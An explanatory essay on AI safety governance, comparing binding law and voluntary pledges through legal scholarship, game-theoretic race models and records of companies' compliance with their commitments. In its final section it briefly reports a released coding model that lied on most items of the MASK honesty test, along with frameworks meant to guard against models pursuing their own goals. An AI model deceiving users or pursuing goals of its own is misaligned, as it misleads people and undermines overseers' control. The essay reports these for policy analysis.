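# Which AI safety functions need binding institutions and which work as soft coordination

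## What binding and voluntary mean, and the five tasks compared

AI safety policy is the body of laws, pledges, standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some of it is legally binding and some is voluntary, and in 2026 the United States had both kinds. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told federal agencies to design a framework through which developers can show the government their most capable models before release, but developers can decline without breaching the order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a state law in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical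 safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and a developer that fails to do so risks a civil penalty.

AI safety policy consists of several separate tasks. Some may need a legal duty behind them, while others may get done well enough, perhaps better, without one. Testing, for example, is optional, while reporting is compulsory. That difference may be justified if companies gain something from having their models tested and nothing from reporting their failures. It may also be an accident of which government took up which problem first.

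### Obligation, precision and delegation

A binding rule is a legal duty on a company or a state, whether or not anyone enforces it well. Soft coordination means pledges, standards, guidelines and information sharing that the law does not require. A judge can tell the two apart, but the distinction is a poor guide to how an arrangement will work, because two duties with equal legal force can differ enormously in what they require and in who checks compliance.

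Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, offer a better tool. They place any arrangement on three scales:

- Obligation is the degree to which the law binds the parties, so that others can hold their conduct against legal rules and procedures.
- Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, allow or forbid.
- Delegation is how much authority the parties have handed to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make new rules.

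Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A rule can be binding but vague. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a legally binding treaty, but most of its commitments are general exhortation, and no independent body oversees them. A text can also be precise and have officials following it up without being legally binding. Agenda 21, the plan for sustainable development that governments adopted in Rio in 1992, sets out detailed norms on many subjects. The governments clearly did not intend it to be legally binding, and they left its implementation to UN agencies with modest powers.

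A selection from the classification that Abbott and colleagues give shows the spread:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Early European antitrust rules | High | Low | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on ozone | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Ozone Convention | High | Low | Low |
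| Agenda 21 | Low | High | Moderate |
| World Bank; UN specialized agencies | Low | Low | Moderate |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security; technical standards | Low | High | Low |

In their usage, a vague treaty counts as partly "soft" even if it is binding, which is confusing when the question is whether a task needs a legal duty. It is clearer to describe the Vienna Convention as binding, with low precision and low delegation, and to keep "soft" for arrangements that carry no legal duty.

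A precise rule does not always constrain people more than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 40. A sign reading "drive slowly" will slow them down more than a speed limit of 55. The effect of a vague rule also depends on who interprets it. The US Sherman Antitrust Act forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which could mean almost anything, but courts and agencies have built a dense body of precedent on it. Without such precedent, the party whose conduct is in question usually interprets the rule.

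This is probably the most useful point in the scheme for AI, since nobody can yet specify adequate safeguards for next year's models. A vague duty may work tolerably if it is backed by a binding institution, meaning a body with legal power to demand information, inspect, decide or punish, but without one it is close to a pledge.

Some lawyers reject the scales. Legal positivists hold that a rule either is law or is not, and that "soft law" is a confused idea. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, reply that the two camps are looking at different stages. A judge ruling on a breach needs a yes-or-no answer, but negotiators drafting a text can adjust how binding it is in practice by wording it loosely or leaving out any third party.

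Their survey of the literature also describes the trade-offs between hard and soft law. Hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it has more serious consequences, and it can set up courts or monitors to fill gaps the drafters left. But parties bargain longer and harder over it, and they find it difficult to change afterwards. Soft law is easier to agree on and revise, and it is open to companies and campaign groups as well as states.

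A framework can also be voluntary in law but hard to refuse in practice. The American arrangement for early access to models may be an example. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system, although the June order expressly rules out reading its text as authority for mandatory licensing.

None of the three scales measures results. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition, because otherwise nobody could investigate whether legal rules produce more of it. Shaffer and Pollack follow the legal scholar Kal Raustiala in distinguishing compliance, which means only that conduct matches the rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. When the California Legislature required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, for example, it recorded in the same act that the major ones were already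 doing so voluntarily, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Perfect compliance by those companies would therefore show little about whether the law caused their conduct. A change in what they disclose, or disclosure by companies that had not published before, would be stronger evidence.

### Companies and states

Binding rules include national and state laws that govern companies, such as California's statutes, and treaties between countries. The two are enforced very differently. A company that breaks the law faces prosecutors and courts whose authority it cannot opt out of. A country that breaks a treaty often faces no court, and each party tends to interpret its own obligations. Most arms control agreements also let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

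A task can therefore be mandatory at one level and voluntary at the other. A national duty makes sense where companies have reasons to avoid the task, and a treaty makes sense where states do, or where one lax state would undo the efforts of the rest. Often one of these conditions holds without the other. A government might compel companies to report incidents and then swap the reports with foreign regulators under a working agreement. Abbott and colleagues note that such agreements are often explicitly non-binding. Conversely, a treaty on what governments may do with their own military systems would bind states but not private developers.

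Some problems need binding rules at both the international and national levels. The Montreal Protocol binds states, but national law governs the factories that made ozone-depleting chemicals. According to Shaffer and Pollack, domestic legislation also strengthens international commitments, because people can hold their own government to that legislation.

### The five tasks

Norm setting means writing down what a careful developer does, based on research findings, company practice and political demands. The result can be a principle, a technical standard, or a threshold above which extra safeguards apply. Standards bodies, government institutes and groups of companies do most of the drafting.

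Capability evaluation establishes what a model can do, and especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. It requires access to the model and a set of tests, which the developer's own staff, a government institute or an outside laboratory can run. The decision about whether to release the model is separate, and someone else may make it.

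Incident reporting begins with a failure or a near miss. Whoever notices it, usually the developer, tells an authority, other companies or the public, which creates a record that others can learn from. California also lets members of the public file reports.

Compute accounting means measuring and declaring who holds how much computing power and what they used it for. Developers, data center operators and chip makers have the raw figures. The most important figure for a single model is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. California's law counts a model as a frontier model if its training compute, including later fine-tuning, exceeds 10^26 operations.

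Verification means that someone other than the declarer checks whether a declaration is true or whether a party is keeping a rule. The examiner reviews the declaration and any available evidence (documents, logs, machines, staff) and reaches a finding, which may be that the evidence is inconclusive. Verification of a company's claims and controls is usually called an audit. Verification between states may rely on inspectors or satellites.

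The tasks should be considered separately because one law can treat them very differently. California's frontier AI law sets a fixed deadline and a named recipient for incident reports. For capability evaluation, it requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then to comply with it. The framework is therefore legally binding, but the company decides what it says. The provisions on outside examiners are looser still. The developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved, so it could arguably comply by truthfully reporting very little involvement.

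### Who does the work

- Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the models and hold most of the information that anyone else would need.
- AI safety institutes are government bodies of technical specialists, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which test models and publish research, mostly without power to compel anyone.
- National regulators and prosecutors enforce duties on companies. In the United States much of this falls to individual states: AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, covers the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted.
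- The European Union legislates for companies in all its member states at once. Its AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly without national legislation.
- International bodies, among them the UN, the OECD and the standards organization ISO, bring governments and experts together to draft texts, most of which are recommendations or voluntary standards.

### What arms control, chemicals and finance can teach

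AI rules are too new to provide much evidence on their own. California's reporting duty, for example, is less than a year old. Older regimes in arms control, chemicals and finance have decades of records, and they share with AI the features that make rules hard to keep. The people who know the facts have reasons to hide them, whether about missiles, a manufacturing process or a bank's bad loans. Much of the harm falls on outsiders who had no say. The rules are also so technical that legislators cannot write them without specialists, many of whom work for the parties the rules are meant to restrain.

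These fields also cover much of the range in the table above. The US–Soviet treaties were precise and left almost nothing to third parties. The International Monetary Fund's charter obliges members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies, while the Fund's officials have wide discretion.

The comparison between arms control and AI is weakest on how fast the technology changes. Shaffer and Pollack report the objection that hard law works badly when it assumes fixed conditions but the situation requires constant adjustment. The missiles that negotiators counted changed little over ten years, whereas the leading AI models change within months. Precise rules therefore become outdated faster in AI, and their success in arms control is only modest evidence that they would work for AI.

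Another difference is that models can be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who obtains the file can duplicate it with almost no effort while the original stays in place. Much disarmament centers on counting a stockpile and then destroying it, which has no close equivalent for models. Chips are physical objects, so the arms control analogy is much stronger for compute accounting than for anything that depends on tracking models.

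The most capable AI models also come from only a handful of companies, whereas chemical regulators deal with thousands of plants and financial regulators with thousands of banks. Having so few companies makes them easier to watch, and makes a voluntary understanding among them more plausible than the history of the chemical industry would suggest. This advantage may not last, as the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

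## When a rule keeps itself and when it needs enforcement

Some rules need almost no enforcement. Drivers keep to the same side of the road mainly because anyone who switches sides will crash. Taxes need enforcement because each person gains by paying less while everyone else keeps paying. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes these two situations and gives a rough test of whether a voluntary AI safety rule can last.

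### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Suppose two AI developers are each choosing a format for safety incident reports. Each wants to be able to read the other's reports, and format A is slightly better than format B. In each cell below, the first number is developer 1's payoff and the second is developer 2's.

| | Developer 2 uses format A | Developer 2 uses format B |
|---|---|---|
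| Developer 1 uses format A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Developer 1 uses format B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both developers use A, one that switches to B sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0, so nobody has to punish it for switching. The hard part of a coordination problem like this is agreeing on a standard in the first place. The developers could also get stuck on B, because neither gains by switching alone. A body with enough standing to propose a joint switch helps, even if it cannot compel anyone.

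Now suppose the same two developers are deciding how thoroughly to test a model before release. Testing takes time, so a developer that skimps on it wins customers from a rival that does not.

| | Developer 2 tests carefully | Developer 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 tests carefully | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer 1 cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developer 1 gets a higher payoff by cutting corners whatever developer 2 does (5 instead of 3 if developer 2 tests carefully, 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't). The same is true for developer 2, so both cut corners and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested carefully. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge to test carefully does not change these payoffs, so the pledge alone gives neither developer a reason to keep it.

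Small changes in the payoffs can change a developer's best choice. If cutting corners alone had a payoff of 2 instead of 5, a developer that expected its rival to test carefully would do so too, while one that expected corner-cutting would still cut corners. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game, and the parties need reassurance about each other more than they need threats. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game.

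Researchers disagree about what kind of game an AI race is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual view that racing to artificial general intelligence is each side's best choice whatever its rival does, on the grounds that racing increases the dangers to the racer too and makes the rival more likely to race. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, considers a prisoner's dilemma plausible for frontier AI but does not claim to have established it. He cites a formal model in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma for only part of the parameter range and an assurance game elsewhere.

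Racers may not want a voluntary safety rule at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. Within a single round, the players gain nothing by agreeing to be safe, but the risk from unsafe play accumulates. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the accumulated risk wipes out an unsafe player's winnings. Mutual safety is better for them only if p is above about 13%. Companies that believe their own risk is below the equivalent threshold have no selfish reason to want a safety rule, however much an accident would hurt other people.

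### When repeated dealing is enough

Developers face the same rivals repeatedly, so a company that cheats can expect others to stop cooperating. Suppose everyone starts with restraint, and if anyone cheats, the others respond by cheating from then on. Let T be the payoff per round from cheating alone, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual cheating, with T > R > P. A cheater gets T for k rounds before the others respond, and P in every round after that.

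The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. It is low for a company that is impatient or doubts there will be many more rounds.

Permanent restraint is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).

Cheating is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

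The left side is today's value of one unit of payoff received when the others respond. On the right, the numerator is what a company gains per round by cheating, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls once the others respond. In the testing example T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the others respond after one round, δ must be at least 0.5. If they take three rounds, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.5, about 0.79, and if they take twelve, about 0.94. A voluntary rule therefore requires everyone to be more patient when companies can hide their conduct for longer.

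With these numbers, a voluntary rule holds fairly easily. A company that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's would meet the condition even if its cheating stayed hidden for six years. AI is probably harder because a cheater can keep what it gained. In the formula, the cheater ends up at P like everyone else, but a developer that secretly gets ahead may stay ahead. If it still earned 2.5 per round after the others responded, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the same company would cheat if it could hide for a little over two years. If it still earned 3 or more, the rule would fail however much the company valued future profit.

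Cheating may also never come to light at all. Dasdan proves a condition for this case, with ψ as the probability that the others detect a one-round breach. The threat of permanent retaliation sustains restraint if

(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δψ(R − P).

When detection is certain, this condition matches the earlier formula for k = 1. With the payoffs from the testing example, the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + ψ), so δ must be at least 0.67 if the others catch half of all breaches and 0.91 if they catch a tenth. This assumes no false alarms. If monitors sometimes accuse honest parties, a threat to abandon the agreement at the first alarm will eventually end it even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) lists false findings and private monitoring among the factors that could make an AI agreement harder to reach. Repeated renewal could make it easier, because parties that expect a longer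 future together have more to lose.

A model of the AI race shows more precisely what transparency can do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning that developers should slow down to let safety research catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when profit-maximizing firms would do this without government intervention. Two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (the maximum), while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm is past the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a lag L.

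A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival finds out. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work, and the firm keeps it if the rival then races too. What happens next depends on the disaster risk:

- At low risk, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, because each firm can earn more by racing than it would get from pacing together.
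- At intermediate risk, pacing can hold if the lag stays below a cutoff. Racing is also a stable outcome, so each firm has to expect restraint from the other.
- At high risk, pacing can hold at any lag, since each firm has enough reason to protect itself.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as staff from the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag and so make pacing possible under more conditions. The benefit is greatest in the intermediate case. Observation alone cannot help in the low-risk case, where risk is low relative to the profits at stake for the firms. The model leaves out losses to the public, so a risk that society would consider intolerable could still be too small to slow the firms down. That is a strong argument for a legal duty, even if everyone can see what everyone else is doing.

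### What a legal duty adds

A company that thinks only about money will comply with a legal duty if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds its gain from the breach. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, apply the same principle to treaties. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain from the violation. A punishment that matches the harm to the other party or mirrors the violation may be fairer, but neither feature affects whether the threat works.

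A binding rule may fail to deter violations if the expected penalty is smaller than the profit from breaking it. New York's frontier AI law allows a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. Suppose a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $41.7 million a month, could release a product a month early by skipping a required step. If that product brings in a tenth of the company's sales at a 50% profit margin, the company would gain about $2.1 million, and the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. If the authorities caught half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed $4.2 million to deter the company.

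Lawsuits and bad publicity may hurt an organization that breaks a rule more than the fine does. Some duties are also so easy to meet that a small penalty is enough. Filing a routine report takes a few hours of staff time, so an organization is tempted to break the rule mainly when the contents are embarrassing.

Legal penalties and informal retaliation can also work together. If a company risks both a fine F and the collapse of a voluntary understanding, it will refrain from a one-round breach when

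T − R ≤ ψ × [F + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)].

In the testing example, with δ = 0.5 and a 50% chance of detection, the gain from cheating is 2 and the expected loss from retaliation is only 1. A fine of 2 adds an expected loss of 1, which makes up the difference. But the chance of detection, ψ, multiplies both the fine and the loss from retaliation, so no fine will deter a breach that nobody can detect. The most useful legal powers are therefore often those that help uncover breaches, such as demanding records, entering premises or protecting whistleblowers, which make both the fine and informal retaliation more credible.

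### The dispute over compliance records

Countries seem to keep most of their treaties, and few treaties provide for serious punishment. Scholars disagree about whether this means punishment is unnecessary.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states rarely break treaties on purpose. They attribute many apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, to governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, and to the time that large social and economic changes take. Officials also have reasons to follow an existing rule. Reassessing its costs and benefits every time takes resources, the negotiations have already fitted the rule to the state's interests, and people generally feel obliged to obey the law. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which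 an inconvenient commitment put compliance seriously in doubt. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to mobilize and of doubtful use. If they are right, clearer texts and help for weak governments should achieve more than sanctions. But they acknowledge that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and they call the tendency to comply a background assumption.

Downs and colleagues answer that a good compliance record may only mean that states chose easy treaties. They compare this to a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in her district, which have lost 75% of their rehearsals, play no more wrong notes at concerts than the well-funded ones in the next district. She doesn't consider that her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

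Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth of cooperation by how much it makes states change their behavior, compared with having no treaty. Deeper treaties need stronger punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

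Their historical cases mostly fit. The first US–Soviet strategic arms agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and its successor, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, governments used sanctions only once under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. When they agreed on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, under which retaliation goes ahead unless the offender stops or pays compensation, or the members unanimously reject it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and the parties cheated on it in ways that are hard to attribute to weak capacity. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American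 aircraft carriers were nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000.

The treaties from the end of the Cold War are hard cases for this argument. START cut strategic warheads by about 40% without provisions for punishing a breach. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so such treaties may be shallower than they look. That is plausible, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, because they could say of almost any deep agreement that survived without punishment that the parties would have changed course anyway.

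Clear drafting and technical help should be enough to solve a coordination problem, and probably to secure compliance with a rule that requires little of anyone. They are unlikely to be enough when a rule requires a party to give up a real advantage, and a long record of compliance with easy rules is weak evidence that parties would comply with a rule like that.

The same reasoning shows that a rule can be more effective than another even if it is violated more often. Suppose a developer would test each model for eight weeks without a rule. If a rule requires six weeks, the developer complies without changing its behavior. If a rule requires twenty weeks, the developer might stop after fifteen, which violates the rule but adds seven weeks of testing. Counting violations would favor the six-week rule, even though it had no effect.

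Even a real change in behavior may not solve the problem. Chayes and Chayes mention that the parties to the international whaling convention complied fully with their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Fifteen weeks of testing would also fail to solve the problem if the tests could not detect the danger.

### Which tasks need agreement between countries

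Companies often operate in many countries, and a government that enforces a rule at home may find that its neighbors do not. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a way to decide which tasks states should handle together. They look at four factors that give states a reason to do so:

- Cross-border externalities, where a system built in one country harms people in another.
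- Regulatory arbitrage, where companies relocate to avoid stricter rules.
- Uneven governance capacity, where some governments lack the means to do the task themselves.
- Interoperability, where incompatible national standards split markets or make safety measures less effective.

They apply these to nine policy areas in data, compute and model governance. They find strong benefits from international work in five: overseeing the companies that provide computing power, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, and content provenance, meaning ways to trace where a piece of content came from. The benefits are lower or mixed in the other four: privacy, tracking where training data came from, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias in models. In these four areas, governments can make rules nationally or with less international involvement, according to a summary by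 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that worked on the report.

A strong case for international work does not by itself justify a treaty. Interoperability is largely a coordination problem, which a voluntary standard can solve. Countries with less capacity need money and training, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Externalities and arbitrage look more like prisoner's dilemmas between governments, because a lax country can attract companies while other countries bear part of the harm. *AI regulation*, an analysis of how companies respond to differences between national rules, describes companies sharing some of their gains with a local jurisdiction, which encourages it to keep its rules weak. A shared method may therefore be enough for evaluations if the main obstacle is incompatible tests, but a treaty may be needed if companies move to avoid being tested.

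International rules also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists constraints on national sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiments and long negotiations between countries with different priorities. Having less room for experiments is probably the most serious drawback for AI at present, because governments do not yet know which rules work and learn more by trying different ones.

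### Questions to ask about each task

Five questions follow from all this, and the answers can differ between companies and states:

- Does anyone gain by defecting, that is, by breaking the rule while others keep it? If not, a published standard may be all that the task needs.
- Can others see it? If they can, and soon, the threat of losing their cooperation may be enough.
- Does whoever holds the information want to keep it hidden? If so, someone else needs the power to demand it or to look for it.
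- Can one laggard spoil the result for everyone? A voluntary rule that most companies or countries follow is still useful for some tasks, but for others it fails if a single one stays out.
- How costly is a late response? If a cheater can build a lasting lead, or cause harm that nobody can undo, punishing it afterwards is a poor substitute for checking beforehand.

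## How far companies have kept voluntary safety pledges

AI companies have made several sets of nonbinding safety promises to governments. The best known are their 2023 commitments to the White House, their 2024 commitments to the British and South Korean governments in Seoul, and an accord that six of them signed with President Trump in September 2026. Most evidence of whether they kept these promises comes from what the companies choose to publish. The chemical industry's promises around 1990 about pollution are easier to judge because US law already required chemical plants to disclose their emissions. Researchers could therefore compare companies that had made a promise with companies that had not.

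### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor their compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a company one point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

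The average score was about 53%, or 52% in one version of the abstract. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The commitments themselves varied just as widely:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
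| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give two different averages for weight security in different places. The average is 17% if the software firm Palantir scores zero and 23% if it gets full marks. Weight security was the worst result either way.

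The best result, for labeling audio and images, is less impressive than it looks, partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and had nothing to label. The eight that did still averaged 84%, and six of them sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind a shared labeling standard. Labeling is close to a pure coordination problem, since a label is more useful when everyone's software can read it, so the theory would predict a high score.

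Companies also did better on the easy or attractive parts of a commitment than on the rest. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps to market them, but only five published safety evaluations. Every company belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing it with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

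These scores measure disclosure, and that is their main limit. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company that kept the others without saying so would count as having broken them. This matters most for weight security, because a detailed account of the defenses could help a thief. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues reply that every weight security indicator was publicly met by at least one company, so others could have disclosed more without much danger. That is a fair point about transparency, but it doesn't show whether the companies that disclosed less were protecting their weights.

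The scores can also be too generous. The researchers took company documents at face value and gave credit for modest steps. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments' vague wording made this hard to avoid. Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met one commitment by paying outsiders for finding flaws, but in the summer of 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that their programs excluded "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

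Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show that the commitments had changed anything. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed, and no scores from before July 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, were among the first seven companies to sign. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the 74% may reflect what those companies would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues raised the same objection about treaties.

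### The Seoul commitments

The next set of promises was easier to check. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

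Many companies missed the deadline. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, a civil society tracker found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that ran the tracker, named Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that had not fully met the commitments.

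More frameworks followed, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

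Some published frameworks left out the hardest parts of the promise. METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI gave no conditions for halting development.

xAI illustrates the difference between having a framework and following it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes its first version, from February 2025, as mostly placeholders. The fuller version came out six months late. It barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, replies that the danger of losing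 control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models do.

Better-prepared companies have also interpreted their own rules in their favor. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the company's framework then required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It admits it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. OpenAI's interpretation may have been reasonable, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide the question before the release.

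Companies have also been late with routine documents. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, and that OpenAI had published the model card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Three months later, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025).

### Weakened promises to pause

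The most serious retreat has been from pledges to pause development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but Anthropic dropped that commitment from version 3.0 in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, now allows the company to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do.

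Anthropic's explanation is partly an argument about honesty. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company that must stop when a test comes out badly has an incentive to judge the result favorably. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave a more familiar reason, that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

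Kaplan's reason closely fits the prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky's is harder to deal with, because it would apply equally to a legal duty to pause if the company still ran the tests. It is a better argument for having someone outside the company run the tests than for dropping the commitment.

It is debatable whether these changes broke the Seoul promise. The text lets companies change their approach if they explain the changes publicly, and Anthropic did. But a framework without a commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain. Anthropic has also revised the policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more from February 2026 on.

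Broader scorecards show little progress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, and its July 2026 successor both averaged grades from outside experts on a scale from 0 to 4.3:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
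| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 |

Among the eight companies in both editions, the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and only Meta improved. The changes at the top are too small to mean much, especially since the institute added two indicators on real-world harm and military use. The institute also relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what companies report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objects that the index penalizes companies that let customers download models and add their own controls. These are reasons to distrust the exact grades, but they cast less doubt on the finding about pauses, which rests on changes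 to published documents.

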